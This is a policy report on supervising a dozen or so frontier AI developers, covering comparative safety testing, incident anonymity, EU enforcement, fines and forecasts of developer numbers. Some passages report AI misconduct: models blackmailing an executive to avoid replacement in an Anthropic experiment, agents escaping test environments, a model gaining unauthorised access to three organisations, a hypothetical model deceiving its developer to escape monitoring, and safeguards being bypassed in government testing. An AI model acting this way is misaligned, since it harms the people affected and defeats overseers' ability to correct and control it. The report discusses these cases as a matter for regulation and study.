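Giving several companies' models the same test avoids most of the trouble with definitions. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had examined, though some took much more effort than others. The testers needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. Each developer could truthfully have said that it had such safeguards, and only the common test showed how much better one set was.

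In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models. On questions designed to provoke false statements, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which company did better depends on how bad it is for a model to refuse a question it could have answered. A regulator would have to decide that before grading the developers, just as the bank regulators chose their hypothetical recession before they saw the results.

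METR's pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon may be the closest thing to a horizontal review by an outsider. All five companies took part voluntarily. A regulator with legal powers could also include unwilling developers, which may well be the ones it most needs to examine.

### Ten years without an accident, in one year

If ten developers go a year without a catastrophic accident, the regulator has only ten firm-years of experience, too little to rule out a frightening level of risk.

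Assume that every firm has the same chance *p* of an accident each year and that accidents are independent. The chance that all ten firms avoid one is (1 − *p*)^10. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.26.

A year without accidents at a dozen developers can't rule out an accident risk of about one in four per developer per year. Even if the true risk were 10 percent, there would be no accidents in about one year out of three.

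A regulator would need about 300 firm-years without an accident to bring the upper bound on the annual accident rate down to 1 percent. With ten developers, that would take 30 years, and the models would change completely in that time. With 2,000 chemical sites, a single year without an accident would bring the bound down to 0.15 percent. The calculation understates the risk from AI, because developers copy each other's methods and a flaw in one company's models may be present in all of them.

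A regulator can't rank the companies by counting accidents. If one developer has an accident and nine don't, bad luck could easily explain the difference. The regulator would learn much more by investigating how the accident happened.

Regulators can get more data from events that happen more often, such as AI agents escaping their test environments. If one company reports 12 escapes in a year and another reports 30, chance alone would rarely explain the gap. But the second company might run three times as many agents or monitor them better. Regulators would need to know how many agents each company runs and how it looks for escapes, or they would end up punishing the company that searches most carefully.

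Tests can give far more precise estimates than accident records because officials can repeat them as often as they like. If a model fails all 1,000 independent attempts at a task, the upper bound on its success rate is about 0.3 percent, though that figure applies only to the task and the methods the testers used.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A company can also learn only a limited amount by copying its rivals. If it adopted the best existing practice on every point, it would score the 51 percent that Stelling and colleagues calculated overall, and only 28 percent for analysing and evaluating risk.

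Nearly all 12 companies scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and none scored even 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. If a regulator graded the companies only against each other, the best one would get the top mark despite a poor answer.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers placed models from several companies in a fictional office, where each model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. A ranking would have put DeepSeek-R1 first of the five, even though it attempted blackmail in most trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and all of these models are now out of date.

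Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry without any company appearing to fall behind.

Bank stress tests have also missed risks. Bernanke acknowledged that the 2009 test left out several, including the risk that a bank runs out of cash. In 2022, the Federal Reserve's main test used a hypothetical recession in which interest rates fell. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed the following March, after rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank was not yet due to take the test, but a scenario with falling rates would not have revealed the danger anyway.

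Grading against written expectations, as the Federal Reserve now requires, helps only if the expectations aren't based on the companies' current practices. Stelling and colleagues took theirs from older industries. A regulator could also reserve part of every review for a question that no developer asks itself, and have people outside the industry suggest it.

Feedback from regulators can make the problem worse. If officials tell nine companies about the safeguard that the tenth uses, all ten may adopt it, and then one attack could defeat every frontier model at once. Spreading good practice is probably still worthwhile, but regulators should be wary of persuading every developer to rely on the same defence.

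### Anonymous, but everyone can guess

In its annual report, New York's AI office must anonymise and aggregate what it publishes about critical safety incidents. That will be difficult with perhaps five companies on the register.

Suppose the first report mentions one incident, in which a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring. Readers start with five possible companies, and each of the four that had no such incident can rule itself out. If the report adds that the model ran inside a social network, only Meta and xAI are left, and each of them knows which of the two it was.

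Anonymity works much better in aviation than among a dozen AI developers. NASA receives around 100,000 confidential reports a year from pilots and other aviation workers, and removes identifying details from them. Statistical agencies often refuse to publish a figure based on fewer than three companies, because each company could subtract its own number and learn about the others. If New York followed that rule, it might have nothing to publish about incidents in most years.

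The office could combine several years of incidents, but its warnings would arrive late. It could describe the technical lesson and leave out the circumstances, which is probably the best choice when the lesson is clear without them. Or it could ask the legislature for permission to name the companies. The Federal Reserve normally keeps examination results secret, but it published each bank's results in 2009 because it thought openness would restore confidence.

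Publicly naming developers can discourage them from reporting, even when reporting is compulsory. A developer has to judge for itself whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk," and the prospect of headlines gives it a reason to decide that it doesn't. Officials can still compare the full reports privately, and New York's office can pass them to other government bodies.

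### Trade secrets and competition law

The letters that regulators send at the end of a horizontal review raise a similar difficulty, because they can reveal one company's practices to another. Guynn and Williams want banks to receive the results of a review in confidence, including comparisons with the other banks. A bank in a group of 19 may not be able to tell which competitor each dot on a chart represents. But if a developer in a group of five learns that one company screens its users' requests in an unusual way, it will probably know which company that is.

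The regulator can describe a practice in general terms and ask its inventor's permission before giving details. It also needs excellent security. Wills warns that hackers could target supervisors because of what they know about each company. A file comparing every frontier developer's security would be even more valuable to hackers, since they could use it to find out whose weights are easiest to steal.

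Competition law is a limited obstacle to collecting this information, because American antitrust law mainly restricts agreements between competitors, and a developer that answers a regulator's questions has not agreed to anything with its rivals. The regulator could still harm competition by passing information back to the companies. If officials told each developer when the others planned to release their next models, the companies could slow down together, or match each other's prices, without ever meeting.

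For years, American antitrust agencies had a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and wages in health care, and lawyers in other industries used it too. A survey was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, and no company accounted for more than 25 percent of any figure. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. A survey of five frontier developers could have met the first three conditions, but the largest developer would have accounted for more than 25 percent of almost any figure weighted by revenue or number of users.

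An AI regulator can avoid most of this by keeping prices, launch dates, customers and training plans out of its feedback. Developers need to know how their rivals test for biological risk, and they can learn that without learning their rivals' release plans.

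## Is enforcement cheaper when only ten firms are covered?

Policing ten firms is cheaper than policing thousands, mainly because a government can find the companies a law covers and detect breaches much more easily. Small numbers help less with proving a breach or imposing a penalty large enough to deter. Proving a breach by a very rich company still takes about two years, and New York's largest fine equals roughly half an hour of a leading developer's revenue.

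### Finding the firms

New York officials can name the likely frontier developers from the news, while a chemical regulator may have to search for sites that never registered. If a large developer stays off the register, the state can charge it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That penalty alone might not deter a developer, since each of five might owe $1.5 million a year in assessments towards the office's costs, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state can also recover unpaid assessments. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists failing to file a disclosure statement among the breaches for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million.

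Even a well-known company may argue that the law does not apply to it. In 2023, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both sued the European Commission for classing them as very large online platforms. They lost, but the court took more than two years to rule. An AI developer would have a further advantage in such a dispute, because it knows how much computation it used and officials mostly have to rely on its figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three think tanks and their allies urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computation and test results.

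### The few companies that made CFCs

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows how cheap enforcement can be when few companies make a dangerous product. These gases were used to cool refrigerators and expand insulating foam, but they damaged the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production and later to end it.

Only five companies made CFCs in the United States, while thousands of businesses used them. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore regulated producers and importers rather than users, giving each producer and importer an annual allowance that it reduced over time. In a 2001 review of its economic programmes, the agency reported that four staff could run this system, compared with an estimated 33 for rules on how businesses used CFCs.

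CFC production was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

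The users were mostly makers of insulating foam. Eighteen Chinese foam companies told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The producers of the CFC-11 are harder to identify. Chinese inspectors found some small unlicensed factories, but they recovered far too little gas to explain the emissions. The big chemical companies that dominated the industry in the 1980s were not suspects. After China cracked down, emissions from the region fell and had returned to their earlier, lower level by 2019.

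So controlling a few known producers worked until other people learned to make the gas and had a reason to. Officials then had to detect production at factories they had never heard of. Measuring the gas in the atmosphere made this possible, though it took about five years. AI regulators have no method as good. Outsiders may notice the data centre that a very large training run requires, but they would probably miss a small company retraining a downloaded model.

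### Noticing a breach

Violations are easier to detect when officials already know whom to watch, because they can question every company repeatedly. In 2025, the European Commission sent more than 80 requests for information to the owners of 24 online services, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Journalists, competitors and safety researchers also follow the leading AI developers closely, at no cost to the regulator.

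Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a company. The public learned that AI agents had escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies disclosed it. A developer that skipped a safety test on an internal model might leave no outward sign. California's law bars retaliation against employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report certain dangers or violations. In an industry of five companies, one well-placed employee at each could in principle be enough to report on the whole industry.

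Noticing a problem may be easier than getting a firm to fix it. In a case opened in April 2024, the Commission provisionally found in December 2026 that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Meta had identified the risk in each of its first four annual risk assessments, but that the risk stayed largely unchanged.

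### Europe's two platform laws

That case falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes the largest online services assess and reduce the risks they create. The heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers unfair competition by companies that control access to other businesses' customers. Both laws let the Commission directly supervise a small number of wealthy technology companies, which makes them the closest available test of enforcement against frontier developers.

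They also cover many of the same companies. In November 2026, the European Commission's public case log listed 28 services owned by about 20 companies. Those companies include Google, Meta, xAI's sister company X, and OpenAI, whose ChatGPT joined the list in August as a search engine. Of the five companies that most clearly count as frontier developers, only Anthropic is missing. The DMA covered fewer companies, seven in 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released third annual report*.

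The Commission put the equivalent of 138 full-time staff on DSA supervision in 2025, nearly six for each service. Supervision cost €42.6 million, or about €1.8 million per service. At that rate, supervising ten AI developers would cost €18 million a year, and supervising 2,000 companies would cost €3.5 billion. Unlike the DMA, the DSA charges the companies it supervises an annual fee to cover these costs, which raised €54.8 million in 2025 for the following year's supervision.

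Even with that much attention per company, cases have been slow.

| Company | Law | Case opened | Fine imposed | Months | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 | €500 million |
| Meta | DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 | €200 million |
| X | DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 | €120 million |
| Temu | DSA | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 | €200 million |
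| AliExpress | DSA | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €550 million |
| Google | DMA | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €890 million |

The European Commission opened 19 formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act from 2023 to the end of 2025, and by November 2026 it had fined three companies. Some of the other proceedings ended in binding promises. For example, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports a settlement with Meta over how users complain.

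A fine may not end the matter either. After the European Commission fined the Chinese shopping site Temu, the company had three months to propose a remedy, a board of national regulators had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan in October 2026, almost exactly two years after it opened the case. The following month, it preliminarily found that Temu had also failed to reduce the risk of illegal products.

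The companies even contest the DSA fee they are charged for their own supervision. In early 2026 there were eleven court cases over the fee, eight of them brought by Meta, TikTok and Google. In 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the first fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act, and appeals are pending. Every company still paid its 2025 fee on time, so the lawsuits have taken up lawyers' time but have not stopped the supervision.

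### Proving that a risk assessment is bad

The Temu fine is the most useful precedent for AI because Temu was fined for the quality of a document it wrote itself. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) objects that Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. Officials needed outside evidence to show what Temu had missed, and Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* reports that an independent testing organisation bought products from the site as a mystery shopper.

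The Commission has taken a similar approach to Meta. Officials called the company's assessment of the risks to under-13s "incomplete and arbitrary" because it neglected outside evidence, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. An AI regulator could likewise reject a developer's claim that its model can't help to make a bioweapon. But testing that claim is far harder than buying a dangerous toy, and explaining the result to a judge takes more expertise.

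European officials can at least argue that a risk assessment is inadequate. In New York, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, so a strict framework is easier to violate than a vague one. California has already had a dispute over whether a developer followed its framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking capabilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. Having few firms helped an outsider spot the possible breach, but it didn't help settle what the framework required.

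### What a fine has to outweigh

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a law if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that it is caught and punished, F is the penalty and G is what it gains from the breach.

New York's Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine describes $1 million as where fines start, but Wiley Rein and EconoTimes call it the maximum. The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

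A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, a realistic figure for OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, takes in $1 million in about ten minutes and $3 million in about half an hour. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

Suppose the developer skips a promised safety test to launch a model a week early, and the model raises the developer's revenue by 5 percent. The extra week is worth $48 million.

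| Penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | Not even certainty would be enough |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | Not even certainty would be enough |
| EU maximum | $1.5 billion | Just over 3 percent |
| One-fortieth of the EU maximum | $37.5 million | Not even certainty would be enough |

The last row is there because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. Google's DMA fines came to about 0.25 percent of its parent company's 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion, while the law allows 10 percent. South China Morning Post's *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (2026) reports that this was still the largest total against any company under that law.

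Watching only ten firms closely can raise p, perhaps from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, which increases the expected penalty nearly tenfold. But p can never exceed 1, so no amount of supervision can make a $1 million fine outweigh a $48 million gain. New York would have to prove 17 separate violations before its fines exceeded that gain.

Delay weakens the penalty further. If the company discounts future costs by 20 percent a year, a $1.5 billion fine due in two years is equivalent to $960 million today. That is still more than enough in this example, but it would not be if executives thought a short lead over their competitors was worth several billion dollars, as some may.

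New York's fines are better suited to enforcing paperwork requirements. If a routine report costs $100,000 to prepare, a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine roughly cancels the saving from not filing it. Incident reports are harder to enforce this way, because the bad publicity could cost a developer much more than the staff time needed to write the report.

In Europe, fines may not deter companies with little revenue. If turnover is below €500 million, 3 percent of it is less than €15 million, so the fixed amount of €15 million applies instead. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product could treat that as a minor expense.

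The AI Act gives the Commission a stronger sanction, the power to restrict a model or remove it from the European market. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, each week off the market would cost it about $190 million. Removal would also cut off every European business that used the model.

### The first cases against AI developers

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have fined a company under a frontier AI law. California's is the only such state law in force, and the state's Attorney General does not seem to have brought a public case under it.

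The EU is furthest along in enforcement. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews story cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Commissioner Virkkunen said that the first requests also covered outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

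According to Uuk, the Commission asked more questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

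Officials moved from new powers to formal questions in about ten weeks, which is quick. The small industry surely helped, because they did not have to work out which of thousands of companies to approach. They also faced pressure to move faster. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the law reached that far. If the companies win this argument, Europe will have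 the staff and the power to fine frontier developers but no authority over some of their most dangerous work.

If the Commission opened cases in January 2027 and they took as long as the DSA cases that ended in fines, it would reach a decision between August 2028 and May 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic would have replaced the models involved several times by then. A fine could still influence how they contain later models, but it would come too late to control the models that escaped.

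### When the government needs the company

A government can close one of 2,000 chemical plants without much effect on the rest of the economy. Closing one of five leading AI developers would disrupt thousands of customers, possibly including the government's own departments, and leave the other four with more power.

Accounting had a similar problem. In 2002, American prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, one of the five firms that audited most large companies, with obstructing justice in the Enron case. The firm collapsed, leaving four. In 2005, prosecutors had evidence that one of the four, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters. They agreed to defer prosecution if it admitted wrongdoing, paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Many people thought the fear of being left with three firms influenced the decision. KPMG's cooperation and the Supreme Court's reversal of Andersen's conviction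 earlier that year may also have influenced it.

European enforcement depends partly on the American government, because almost all the leading developers are American and President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European fines on American technology companies. In September 2025, the EU's trade commissioner held up a fine on Google's advertising business during negotiations with the US over car tariffs, but the Commission imposed it a few days later. It fined Google again in July 2026, when Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reported that new American tariffs were on the way. The pressure has delayed penalties but not prevented them, although nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the fines would otherwise have been larger.

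A regulator could reduce its dependence by choosing penalties that spare existing customers, such as delaying a developer's next model, which nobody relies on yet. In the earlier example, a week's delay would take away exactly what the company gained by skipping the test. None of the three state laws gives officials this power.

### Publicity and a phone call

Formal penalties may matter less when the companies are well known. A minister can call five chief executives, and newspapers will report an investigation into OpenAI but would ignore one into a small chemical plant.

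The DSA has produced some impressive results of this kind. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later. Within four months of the case opening, it had made a binding promise to withdraw the programme from the EU. LinkedIn gave way without a formal case. Three months after the Commission asked how it targeted advertisements, the company announced that it would stop letting advertisers target people based on their membership of LinkedIn groups.

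Neither company gave up anything central to its business. An AI developer would fight much harder to keep its best model on sale. Fame doesn't make every company cooperative, either. After the Commission fined X, its owner, Elon Musk, who also controls xAI, called for the abolition of the EU. X eventually submitted a plan to comply, which the Commission accepted in July 2026, two and a half years after the case opened.

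Research on share prices gives a reason to doubt that bad publicity will deter firms from taking the worst AI risks. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied American companies caught misstating their accounts, and estimated that damage to reputation cost them more than seven times as much as the legal penalties. But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value about equal to their legal penalties, with little extra loss from damage to reputation. Investors and customers seem to punish a company much less for harming strangers than for cheating them.

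Frontier developers could face either reaction. A business deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its computers has good reason to avoid a company whose agents have hacked other organisations. It has much less reason to care whether that company properly tested its model's knowledge of biological viruses, because the people most at risk would probably not be customers.

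## Will the number of frontier developers stay near a dozen?

The number of companies at the very frontier will probably stay at a dozen or fewer, because competing there costs tens of billions of dollars a year. The number above a fixed compute threshold will probably grow, perhaps to about 30 by the end of 2028. The number able to produce any particular dangerous capability will grow fastest, because each capability gets cheaper to develop over time and anyone can copy an open-weight model.

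### Two forecasts

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass various compute thresholds. They took their trends from Epoch AI's database of notable models, using 296 models from 2017 to 2023. For each future year, they went through five steps:

1. They estimated all the computation the world would use for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year.
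2. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest went to running models and to experiments.
3. They drew the largest training run's share of the training total at random, mostly from between 5 and 50 percent.
4. They spread the total across model sizes as in the past, when about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
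5. They filled each size band with models until the computation ran out, then counted the models above each threshold.

They repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the medians, with the range that contained 90 percent of the results.

| Models | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all years | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all years | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
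| Above 10^27 FLOP, all years | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, that year only | 15 (6 to 29) | 15 (7 to 35) |

The numbers in the first three rows rise because the thresholds are fixed while training runs grow. The median in the last row stays between 14 and 16 every year from 2025 to 2028, for a simple mathematical reason.

Suppose the year's largest run has size M and uses a share s of all training computation, so the total is M ÷ s. Kumar and Manning found that models up to any size m have used roughly a fraction m ÷ M of the total. The number of models between one-tenth of M and M is then

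N ≈ ln(10) ÷ s ≈ 2.3 ÷ s.

If the largest run takes 16 percent of the total, about the middle of the assumed range, N is 14. If the share is 5 percent, N is 46, and if it is 50 percent, N is only about five. The formula doesn't include the year, so the flat forecast depends on the assumption that the largest run's share will stay in the same range. The forecast will be wrong if the industry becomes much more or less concentrated.

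Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from how much companies would invest in the largest computing cluster. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment stalled and only one or two developers could keep up, and 528 if investors spent heavily and spread the money widely.

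One forecast gives 24 models for the end of 2026, and the other gives about 30. Both extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

### Checking the forecasts

The lower threshold is easier to check. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly halfway between Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of 2024 (23) and the end of 2025 (45). Another 22 models might have been above the threshold.

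Forecasts for the American threshold of 10^26 are much harder to check, because the leading companies no longer disclose enough. In a table with data to May 2026, Epoch AI gives no training computation for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025. If that is right, GPT-5 fell below the American threshold and used less than a seventh of the computation of xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of seven models above 10^26 by the end of 2025 may therefore have been a little high. Their forecast of 24 by the end of 2026 is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

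Both forecasts count models, but a regulator needs to know the number of firms. The 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. One of the 12, the start-up Inflection, had already stopped competing to build frontier models.

That list averages 2.75 models per developer. At the same ratio, 24 models above 10^26 would mean about nine developers today, which fits the earlier estimate of five near-certain firms and perhaps a dozen in all. The 81 models forecast for the end of 2028 would mean about 29 developers, and 200 models in 2030 would mean more than 70. These developer counts are probably too high, because the busiest companies release several models a year and the model totals include retired ones.

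The forecasts also leave out some firms. Kumar and Manning did not count companies that modify someone else's model, and Epoch counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was built on V3, as one model.

### What keeps the frontier small

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five American developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 615,000. The estimates are rough enough that either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have been ahead.

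OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A newcomer that matched OpenAI at the start of that period and then stopped buying would have had 6 percent of OpenAI's capacity by the end. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

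Very little of this goes to any one training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and might manage 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, could have finished it in five days. Developers spend more on everything around the run, including serving customers and the experiments that show researchers which run is worth doing. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs.

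So crossing the American threshold is far easier than staying at the frontier. Hundreds of companies could get 32,000 chips if they had a good enough reason, but very few could get a million.

Chinese developers also face American export controls on advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Some chips reach China despite the controls. Trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion worth having come through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

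Talent is harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The decline could eventually help developers elsewhere, although researchers who stay in their home countries will not necessarily join a frontier developer.

A company can also leave the frontier by choice. SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, its competitors. A company that earns more from renting out data centres than from its own models might stop developing models.

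The main argument against permanent concentration is that the leading developers do not control most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and the labs of Google and Meta at roughly another 15 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies. A rich newcomer could do the same, so the barriers are money and the knowledge to use it well.

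### Catching up gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Epoch estimates took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. It scored 148.2 on Epoch's general index of capability. Grok 4 had scored 147.4 six months earlier with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, about 86 times as many. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Even so, Kimi K2.5 fell below the European threshold while being about as capable as Grok 4, which was well above the American one.

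The next version shows how far this goes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them at a time. Engineers estimate the computation for the main training run as

6 × active parameters × tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text, usually a word or part of one. K3 would pass 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 only after 160 trillion. For comparison, *Motif 3* (2026) describes a recent model with an emphasis on Korean that its developer trained on 12.5 trillion. K3 has therefore probably crossed the European line and probably not the American one, unless Moonshot used an enormous amount of reinforcement learning afterwards, which the American laws also count.

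Efficiency gains have not made near-frontier models cheap to run, though. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) calculates that running K3 through a standard set of tests cost $2,437. That was 29 percent less than for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.4 times as much as for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Zhipu. The paper concludes that K3 is close to the frontier in both capability and price.

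### Learning from a competitor's model

Distillation is another way to save computation. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

The Trump administration thinks Chinese developers distill American models on an industrial scale. In July 2026, the director of the White House science office said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for doing so, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). American companies find distillation hard to stop because the questions it uses look like any other customer's.

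It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to the catching up. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that distillation alone cannot explain how close K3 came to the best American models, and that Chinese laboratories must be very capable themselves. Moonshot attributes a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over its previous generation to changes in the model's design and training.

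Distillation also has a limit, since a company can only imitate a model it can query. If American developers kept their strongest models for internal use, as they sometimes do for months, competitors could not copy them. Distillation therefore helps companies follow the leading developers more than it helps them take the lead. Followers still matter a great deal to this report's question because they can be dangerous too.

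### Starting from someone else's weights

The cheapest method is to skip most of the training by building on an existing model. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and said it performed as well as leading American systems at a lower cost. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Anysphere later disclosed it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi.

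Other companies sell this as a service. Kimi K3's weights became public on 26 July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). A month later, Feng and Bertoncini announced in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (2026) that customers of their company, Applied Compute, could retrain the whole model.

K3 is too big for a hobbyist to run. Moonshot stores its weights at about four bits each, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes and would fill the memory of 18 H100s. But a medium-sized company can easily rent that many, and it wouldn't need Moonshot's permission to train the model on hacking or virology.

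### How far behind are open-weight models?

Two government bodies have tried to measure the gap between open and closed models: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch has made several estimates, and the newsletter Interconnects gave one in *Kimi K3* when Moonshot announced its model. All of them look for the closed model that an open one matches and count the months between the two releases.

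| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | General | 3 to 5 |
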